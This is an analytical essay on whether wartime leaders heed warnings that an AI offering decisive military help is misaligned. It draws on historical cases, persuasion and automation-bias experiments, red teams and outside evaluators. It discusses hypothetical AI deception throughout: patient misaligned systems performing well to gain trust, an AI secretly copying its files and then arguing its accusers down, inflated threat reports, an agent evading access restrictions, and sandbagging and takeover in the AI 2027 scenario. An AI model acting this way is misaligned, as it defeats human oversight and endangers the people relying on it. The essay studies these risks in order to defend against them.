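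Ambiguity has the best support of the three conditions because Engelmann and colleagues tested it directly. To test the other two, researchers could threaten people with a shock, ask some about the shock and others about something unrelated, and let half of each group pay to reduce the harm they were judging.

A leader who is losing a war and has been offered decisive help by an AI is poorly placed to heed a warning that it is misaligned, for three reasons. The warning is about her way out of danger, she can avoid the AI only by facing the enemy without it, and the test results are ambiguous. Another way of holding off the enemy would ease the first two problems, so she might listen more closely.

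### War as a corrector of error

Some theories of international politics also imply that enemies make states more realistic. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition punishes states that fail to adopt what works. A government that deceives itself about its weapons should lose to one that doesn't, and a leader who knows this has a reason to find faults in those weapons before the enemy does.

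In 1941, when Britain was in serious danger, its government looked for problems with a weapon it depended on and believed the bad news it found. Bombing was then Britain's main way of attacking Germany, and crews were reporting good results. Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell had a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt compare their reports with more than 600 photographs taken on the raids. Butt found that only about one in three aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Senior air officers disputed this finding, but Churchill took it seriously, and the air force put more effort into navigation.

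The political scientist Stephen Van Evera is much less hopeful. In *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (2002), he argues that states are bad at evaluating themselves because honest evaluation threatens the jobs and status of the people in charge. Those people obstruct or punish the evaluators, so false ideas survive.

The American navy, for example, entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo that ran too deep and often failed to explode. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the design, at first blamed the crews. Officers in the Pacific had to run their own tests, firing torpedoes through a fishing net and later at an underwater cliff in Hawaii. The navy did not fix the last major fault until the autumn of 1943, nearly two years after Pearl Harbor.

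Van Evera's argument also applies to peacetime, so it doesn't show that an enemy makes self-evaluation worse. In the torpedo case, the war probably sped up the correction because crews kept seeing their torpedoes miss. But people at war can correct an error only if they can see it and have time to fix it, and both conditions may fail when an AI is misaligned.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

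The builders of the atomic bomb checked a warning about their own weapon while they believed they were racing Germany. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to study how such a bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The heat released could cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. There was a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans.

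Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who was directing much of the bomb project's scientific work, that a bomb might ignite the air or the sea. Compton wrote in a 1956 memoir that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He recalled that they agreed to build no bomb unless the physicists could show reliably that it would not ignite either one. On this account, Compton would accept almost no risk of extinction, even in wartime, because he thought it so much worse than defeat.

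Hans Bethe soon calculated that the reaction would die out. Robert Serber, who was also at Berkeley, recalled that the question was open for only a few hours. But Compton's concern got into a document that went to Washington, and according to Serber, officials there kept noticing it and asking again. If so, wartime leaders were slower to dismiss the warning than their own scientists were.

The physicists had to compare the heat that burning air gains from fusion with the heat it loses as radiation, because a fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest version of the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), using assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger. Even so, the loss was always at least about 1.6 times the gain, and the ratio fell that low only at temperatures far beyond what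 a bomb could produce. The three still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

By then the first test had taken place, on 16 July 1945. Beforehand, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, wrote that when he saw the flash, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

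It isn't clear that anyone set a numerical limit on the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. Compton's memoir also appeared long after the war, when he knew that the bomb had worked without igniting the atmosphere.

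The case is good evidence that people in a race can take a catastrophic warning seriously, but several things made this easy. Teller was one of the builders, so nobody could dismiss him as an outsider or an opponent of the bomb. Physicists could calculate the answer, and doing so barely delayed the project. The answer was also the one they wanted, so we don't know what Washington would have done if Bethe had calculated a 2% risk. A reassuring calculation can also be wrong. In 1954 physicists from the same laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb that was about two and a half times as powerful as they predicted, because they misjudged how one of its ingredients would react.

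### Pauses, a hotline and a memorandum

Several AI laboratories paused some of their training in 2026 although they were racing each other. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused more training of its most capable models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

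These decisions suggest that rivalry does not always make people ignore warnings. However, the laboratories acted after their agents had attacked real organisations. A leader who waited for that kind of proof from a military AI might wait too long. The August pauses were also short, and because the two leading rivals paused at about the same time, neither fell far behind.

China and the United States have also started to talk about AI accidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan in September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Bessent expected the next round, in November,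 to cover how each country tests advanced models before release.

Both governments evidently think that AI can go wrong in ways that matter to an adversary. But a hotline would mainly help each side show that an intrusion by a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack, and a government can want a hotline for that purpose while still ignoring its own testers. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, so the US government may also have little to report.

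The reason for the talks may even support the main claim. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. If Chan is right, Trump was willing to talk about the risks because he felt ahead, and he might be less willing if China caught up.

The third piece of evidence is a national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster but also sets standards, which Nguyen and Horowitz describe in separate assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. In Nguyen's summary, an AI must perform reliably, hold up in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable when it drifts. Agencies should test it before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off immediately. This is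 much more cautious than the Pentagon's January memo, which treated moving slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. So competition with China did not stop the same administration from asking for AI that people can control.

Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy, and a written standard doesn't show how a leader would react to a failed test. The memorandum also addresses the risk of losing control to suppliers, as well as to misaligned systems. It forbids suppliers to disable or substantially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval, largely because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. A supplier that discovered its model was misaligned would therefore need the government's approval to switch it off.

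An enemy also gives a government a reason to fear sabotage. Enemy agents might tamper with an AI's training data or plant hidden instructions, and an AI that pursued the enemy's aims as a result would be misaligned too. Suppose a leader puts the chance of accidental misalignment at 1% and the chance of sabotage at 3%, for a total of about 4%. If the earlier test detects sabotage as reliably as accidental misalignment, an alarm raises her estimate to about 29%. She might also think there is a 10% chance that the enemy would plant a false alarm. In the earlier example, that suspicion alone was enough to make her accept the AI, but here her estimate would still be about 17%, well above the wartime threshold of 5%. A leader who suspects the enemy of faking the warning should also ask whether the enemy could have tampered with the AI.

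## Judging an AI that offers decisive help

An AI might behave well because testers are watching it, and it can tell people who doubt it that their fears are exaggerated. Neither was true of the American navy's faulty torpedoes or the atomic bomb that Arthur Compton feared. By the time a leader receives a warning about the AI, it may also have served the army well for months and become the leader's main source of news about the enemy.

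### Why good service says little about loyalty

A year of faultless supply planning by an AI can be poor grounds for an army's leader to conclude that the AI is on her side. A misaligned AI seeking control of the army would first need her trust, so it would have as much reason as a loyal one to plan the supplies well. If both kinds had a 90% chance of a faultless year, the good record would multiply the odds of misalignment by 0.9/0.9, or 1, and she should be exactly as worried as she was before.

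A good record does help to rule out misaligned systems that are less patient. Suppose a leader starts with an 8% chance that the AI is misaligned and careless, and a 2% chance that it is misaligned and patient. A careless system has a 20% chance of revealing its misalignment in any month. Assume for simplicity that neither loyal systems nor patient misaligned ones ever show a fault.

| | At the start | After a year without faults |
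|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 90% | 97.2% |
| Misaligned and careless | 8% | 0.6% |
| Misaligned and patient | 2% | 2.2% |

The total chance of misalignment falls from 10% to 2.8%, below the wartime threshold of about 5%. But that threshold assumes that a misaligned AI will take control. A patient system is much more likely to do so than a careless one, and the chance that she has a patient one has gone up slightly.

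If the AI fails a test, she could also make the mistake of weighing that one failure against 300 days of good help. A patient misaligned AI would have helped just as well on those days, so they can't offset a test result that is ten times more likely from a misaligned AI than from an aligned one. Very impressive help may even be a reason for caution, because an AI that can fool the enemy's commanders could probably fool her testers.

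### An AI that can answer the warning

A leader who is warned that an AI is misaligned may ask the AI about the warning. The AI's assurance that it is loyal is not evidence of loyalty, because a misaligned AI would say the same, but its arguments might still persuade her.

The best evidence of how persuasive AI can be comes from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each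 group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after eight hours of coaching, during which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it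 by about 21 pence.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead over the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up.

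Checking 37 claims in an AI's defence, at ten minutes each, would take an adviser more than six hours. Some might still be worth checking. For example, if the AI says it copied its files because an engineer ordered a backup, the adviser's staff can look for the order.

None of this shows that an AI could talk a head of government out of believing a warning. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policies with strangers. A leader would know that she was reading an AI's words, and she might hear the warning in person from someone she had trusted for years. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test spoken conversation or existing relationships, and they note that relationships can make messages unusually effective. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 for those who knew less). The researchers mention that a misaligned AI might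 persuade the people auditing it, but none of their AIs had to defend itself against an accusation.

The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. That is reassuring if the leader can revisit her decision months later, but it hardly helps when she has to act immediately.

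### Soldiers who take a machine's advice

Officers who use an AI every day may follow its advice without needing to be persuaded. In the war against Iran, the US military has reportedly used AI to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which leaves less time to question the information. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested future officers for automation bias by giving a task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the results with those of 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

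Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the experimenters then gave them a recommendation, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong. The experimenters also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and accuracy in practice rounds. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Officers like these might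 well listen to a warning that a system has not been tested enough.

Cadets failed to follow correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, though they acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. The cadets' figure may also be inflated. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of rounds, so they should have received advice in about 519 trials. The analysis has 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to count a cadet who was right and stayed right as rejecting good advice. Starting with the right answer more often would not explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, because it gives people more chances to be talked out of that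 answer.

Aversion to algorithms can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after rejecting correct information from the ship's combat system. This aversion would make a leader more willing to believe a misalignment warning, but also to refuse a loyal AI that could save her country.

The cadets could look at the aircraft themselves, whereas a leader can't look at the enemy's plans to check an AI's forecast. The experiment also didn't test whether people overlook a danger because the machine has raised no alarm, which would be the more likely mistake if an AI were watching for misalignment. A long record of success may make such mistakes more common. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

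When something goes wrong, people may blame the wrong AI. In a naval game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with a separate AI advising on each. They had 30 seconds for every decision but saw the final score only at the end. Players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but often misjudged which adviser's recommendations had hurt them. The analysis included only 26 people. Still, a government that used several AIs could plausibly switch off a loyal one after a disaster and keep the one that caused it.

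### When the AI describes the enemy

If the AI also analyses satellite images and intercepted messages, it can influence how likely the leader thinks she is to lose without its help, and therefore how much risk of misalignment she will accept.

Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of an enemy offensive this week. Without the AI, her chance of defeat is 80% if the offensive comes and 10% if it doesn't. A loyal AI would hold the chance of defeat to 10% either way. She puts the probability that the AI is misaligned at 4%. It now reports that the offensive is coming. A loyal AI would report this 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, while a misaligned one would always report it, because a frightened leader is likelier to accept its help. With AI takeover ten times as bad as defeat, as before, the numbers are:

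| | Before the report | After it, if she takes it at face value | After it, if she allows for a motive to exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offensive | 30% | 79% | 74% |
| Chance of defeat without the AI | 31% | 66% | 62% |
| Acceptance threshold | 2.1% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Probability of misalignment | 4% | 4% | 10.9% |
| Right decision on these figures | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

In the last column, the leader still believes the offensive is probably coming. But the report is also some evidence that the AI is misaligned, because a misaligned AI would have been more likely to make it than an aligned one. If the report makes her more afraid of the enemy and she forgets that it should also make her more suspicious of the AI, she makes the wrong choice.

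Her own scouts could find out whether the offensive is coming. If they confirm it, the probability of misalignment falls back to 4.4%, the threshold rises to 7.1%, and she should accept. If they establish that no offensive is coming, the probability of misalignment rises to 29%, and she no longer needs the AI's help. Her officers can likewise check a deadline, such as the AI's claim that the front will collapse by midnight, only if they have another way of seeing the front.

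An AI that gives a leader a false picture of a war can do harm even if it never disobeys an order. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That requires, among other things, sensing one's surroundings accurately, so on their account she could lose control of the war because her information was distorted. Rendall and colleagues write that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced systems, so a loyal AI might mislead her too.

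### Whether war hastens deployment

Some governments may have few scouts or analysts left. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study conflicts such as civil wars and proxy wars. They suggest that a weak state in a long war might use AI to replace people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making, leaving fewer who could notice or overrule a misaligned system. They think this danger would be smaller if the AI assisted people instead, and that AI might even improve a weak state's record-keeping and reduce corruption.

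Their main hypothesis about deployment is that conflict makes armies adopt AI too hastily. War makes delay more harmful, and if making a system safer also makes it slower or less capable, commanders have a reason to accept a less safe one. The opposing hypothesis is that war makes armies more careful, because an unpredictable weapon can be disastrous in battle and its failure can ruin the politicians who approved it.

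Kempkey and colleagues call this part of their paper the most speculative and don't try to estimate the size of the risk. They say the risk depends on whether safety really reduces performance, and on whether commanders fear defeat more than they fear a weapon they can't control. The Pentagon's January memo fits the main hypothesis, and the president's more cautious June memorandum fits the counter-hypothesis.

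### The committee in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines such a decision. An American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI, Agent-4, for much of its research. Its researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as if the noise disrupted a deliberate effort to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but such probes also give false alarms. The safety team wants OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 until the team can run more tests, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

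After someone leaks the safety team's memo, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. Worried researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned and that continuing to trust it risks an AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up the American lead. The chief executive proposes more safety training and better monitoring while the work continues at almost full speed.

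The reply mixes doubts about whether Agent-4 is misaligned with a reason to take more risk. That reason could make the doubts sound more convincing to a committee that hears both together. The compromise is also weaker than it looks, because a patient system would appear to respond well to the extra training, and Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity. The decision-makers' own wishes could affect the decision too. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the executives and defence officials who decide would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

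Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, and the AI uses the contest with China as an excuse for ever wider deployment and eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company goes back to systems that people can monitor, and humans stay in control, although a small committee holds most of the power. The authors found the racing ending more plausible and say the other is not a recommendation. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, so OpenBrain could lose its lead sooner if it paused. These stories show how the choice might look to the people making it. The authors decided what the committee heard and what happened next, so the stories are not evidence of what a real committee would do.

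### One decision, from the offer to the choice

A country is losing a war, and the company that supplies the AI planning its army's supplies offers to let the AI run the air defences and hunt for the enemy's missile launchers. As in the earlier wartime example, the generals put the chance of defeat at 60% without this help and 10% with it, so the prime minister should accept if the probability of misalignment is below about 5%. But fear may have inflated the 60%, and she may wrongly believe that a year of good service has shown the AI to be loyal. The cadet experiment examined how future officers treat a machine's advice, but nobody appears to have tested whether leaders mistake performance for loyalty.

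If an AI tells a leader on Tuesday to expect an offensive on Friday, she has a deadline, and acute stress may lead her to decide before she has to. Students in experiments hurried under stress, but their deadlines did not come from an AI suspected of being misaligned.

That night an engineer at the supplier finds that the AI secretly copied its files to an outside server. Her report passes through several managers and a ministry, where politicization could soften or stop it. The Vietnam and Iraq cases show that this happens to assessments of an enemy. No one knows how often it happens to misalignment warnings, and those that disappear leave few traces.

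A summary of the warning reaches the cabinet on Wednesday. The prime minister has already said that she wants the AI, so groupthink may keep the doubters quiet, and the engineer is not in the room because the programme is secret. One minister remembers a false alarm last year, which is how the cry-wolf effect begins. Another asks whether the enemy planted this warning, and that suspicion could lead ministers to discount it through reactive devaluation. The prime minister is frightened, and wishful thinking may make the warning seem less credible to her. Her fear could also make her take it more seriously, as it did with people who thought they were about to give a speech. Experimenters have tested these reactions with electric shocks, peace plans and the risk of burglary, but not with a warning about something that also offers to save the person who hears it.

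In the evening she asks the AI about the files, and within seconds it sends her two pages of explanations. The persuasion experiments suggest that she might be impressed, but nobody has run one in which the listener knew that the AI was defending itself against an accusation.

Suppose that before the leader chooses on Thursday, the engineer's finding should raise her estimate of misalignment from 1% to 9.2%, well above the threshold for refusing the AI's help. If two of the errors above each cut the finding's weight by a fifth, 64% of it would remain. Her estimate would rise only to 4.2%, and she would accept the help. Fear could restore the missing weight if it made her listen more closely. Researchers have mostly studied these errors one at a time, so it is unclear whether they add up, overlap or cancel out.

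If she accepts and another warning comes in the spring, she may find it harder to believe because of escalation of commitment. By then the army may also have scrapped its old air defences.

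## Methods for getting warnings heard

A warning can fail at any point between the engineer who finds a fault and the leader who has to act on it, and a remedy for one failure may not fix another. For example, if managers have already stopped the engineer's report, asking a minister to argue against the AI in cabinet won't get the report to the leader.

### Dissenters by appointment

A common remedy for groupthink is a *devil's advocate*, someone whose job is to argue against the option the group prefers. A *red team* is a separate staff that does this on a larger scale, attacking a plan or assessment as an opponent would.

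Appointing people to dissent seems to be better than having no dissent. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, some groups of business students had members who were required to criticise the others' proposal. These groups made better recommendations than groups that sought a consensus, but their members enjoyed working together less.

Sincere dissent seems to work even better than a devil's advocate. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which the experimenters had told one member to play devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters stimulated the others' thinking more, even when the others knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar among employees and managers, who searched for information more fairly when members of their group really disagreed.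 A prime minister would therefore do better to invite the tester who doubts the AI than to ask a loyal minister to play devil's advocate.

A leader could still waste a tester's visit by treating it as a formality. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia in the Johnson White House, wrote in 1968 that George Ball's colleagues turned him into the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. Ball got to make his case, and the others could feel that they had heard both sides.

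After failing to predict the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a small, permanent review unit, often known by the Aramaic phrase *ipcha mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is likely". Its officers criticise the analysts' papers and write opposing ones. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in 2007 that the analysts respected these officers and that the unit's papers went directly to the director and the main decision-makers.

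The unit did not prevent the failure of October 2023. According to Israeli press reports, its head warned in the preceding weeks that a clash with Hamas was becoming more likely. The papers are secret, so it is hard to judge how specific the warnings were, but senior officers kept believing that Hamas was deterred. One possible reason is that people expect such a unit to disagree. If it objects to every assessment, right or wrong, a leader learns nothing from the objection itself and has to judge the arguments. One failure doesn't show that the unit is useless, though, since the errors it corrected would have attracted much less attention.

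A red team can also be biased, depending on who chooses it. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategy. The organisers chose people who already took a darker view of Moscow than the agency did. Team B found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that it might have done so anyway. A red team of committed AI sceptics could likewise suggest that an AI might be misaligned even when tests found no sign of it.

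### Structured techniques and accountability

Intelligence agencies also try to correct the individual analyst's reasoning. The best-known method is the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. This should make her notice evidence that fits every explanation, such as an AI's year of good service.

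In controlled tests, the method has done less well than its popularity suggests. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it made people less inclined to favour their first hypothesis, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and colleagues later tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned it. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained analysts.

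A simpler procedure worked much better. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. A ministry could do the same by asking several testers for separate estimates before they talk to each other. However, the analysts in this experiment had no reason to want a particular answer. Averaging would not remove a bias that all the testers shared, for example because they knew what the minister wanted.

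Another approach is to make people justify their judgments. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999 and found that it helps only under certain conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to well-informed people whose views they don't know and who care about accuracy and the reasoning behind the opinion. They tend to agree with their audience if they know what it thinks, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

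A war cabinet can easily fail to meet these conditions. The ministers know that the prime minister wants the AI, and any inquiry will come after the war and focus on whether the war went well. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found in 1992 that people who expected to be judged on how they made their decisions put less into a failing course than people who expected to be judged on the result. A small parliamentary committee with security clearance could question ministers about their reasoning before they decide, provided its members did not reveal their own opinions.

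Accountability may also limit the effect of strong emotions on judgment. In a 1998 experiment by Lerner and colleagues, people who had watched an infuriating film were harsher towards the people in unrelated accident cases, but less so if they expected to explain their judgments. But Tetlock and Richard Boettger found that accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. A conscientious minister might give weight to the AI's supply record for the same reason.

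### Who appoints and pays the testers

Preventing politicization requires protecting the testers from the people who want a good result. Once someone has softened a test report, dissenters and careful analysts can do little about it.

The best evidence for making auditors independent of those they audit comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when emissions were actually higher. In an experiment with 473 plants, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers made these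 changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped. It would also be harder to check an auditor's findings about an AI's aims than to repeat a measurement of smoke.

The AI companies promised something similar in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that on the 5th both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

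On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that newer evaluators get less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

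OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
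| Does the company pay it? | No | No, but it covers computing costs |
| Can the company block a finding? | No, but it can require narrow redactions | It can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator reveal that redactions mattered? | Yes | Yes |

Neither evaluator is as well protected as the Gujarat auditors were, because the company chose it and could decline to invite it back. Other evaluators do take the companies' money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

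Assessors' limited access to staff is another weakness. Apollo Research, which is also assessing OpenAI, must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

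Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee with a worrying test result might decide not to risk talking about it.

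Outside evaluators have nevertheless published findings that a company would not have chosen to release. On 5 November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that its public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's work began before the September pledges and was separate from them.

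Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but a wartime government could give almost the same reason for hiding a failed test.

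METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is a mild form of the anticipation that Pillar described among intelligence analysts, and it happened without any payment or threat.

### The White House accord, and a government at war

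In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee it all. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. She runs a firm that sells such audits, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

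On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It is too early to say what the audits will find. As a precedent, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found better testing but no meaningful transparency or accountability.

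The pledges and the accord would not bind a government at war. They are companies' voluntary promises about how they will manage their own models, and they don't commit an army to wait for an audit or act on its results. A government could also adapt a model on a secret network that the evaluators have no clearance to enter, or classify the evaluators' findings.

A law could do more. In June Amodei proposed making testing by qualified outsiders compulsory and giving a government agency the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. But the agency would be part of the government that wanted the AI, so how its director was appointed and how it was funded would matter as much as its legal powers. A fixed term for the director and reports to the legislature would make it harder for a leader to silence the agency, though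 a legislature frightened by the same enemy might vote to suspend the law.

### Criteria fixed before the crisis

If a leader decides how bad a test result she can tolerate only after seeing the result, her need for the AI can influence the standard. She could set the standard in peacetime, but she should leave some of it open to revision, because the threat from an enemy can be a good reason to change how much risk she accepts.

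A leader can decide in peacetime, and write down, how much each test result should change her estimate that the AI is misaligned. Suppose the testers agree then that a misaligned AI is ten times as likely as a loyal one to copy files secretly. When war comes, she can still argue that defeat has become more likely and that the highest chance of misalignment she will accept should rise from 0.5% to 5%. But if she wants to treat a misaligned AI as only twice as likely to copy the files, she will have to explain what has changed. The written figure would also give observers an estimate made before anyone needed a particular answer, which historical archives rarely contain.

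AI companies have tried deciding in advance what they will do, through *if-then commitments* to take certain precautions if a model becomes capable of certain harms. Anthropic made such a commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Under the new version, it would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

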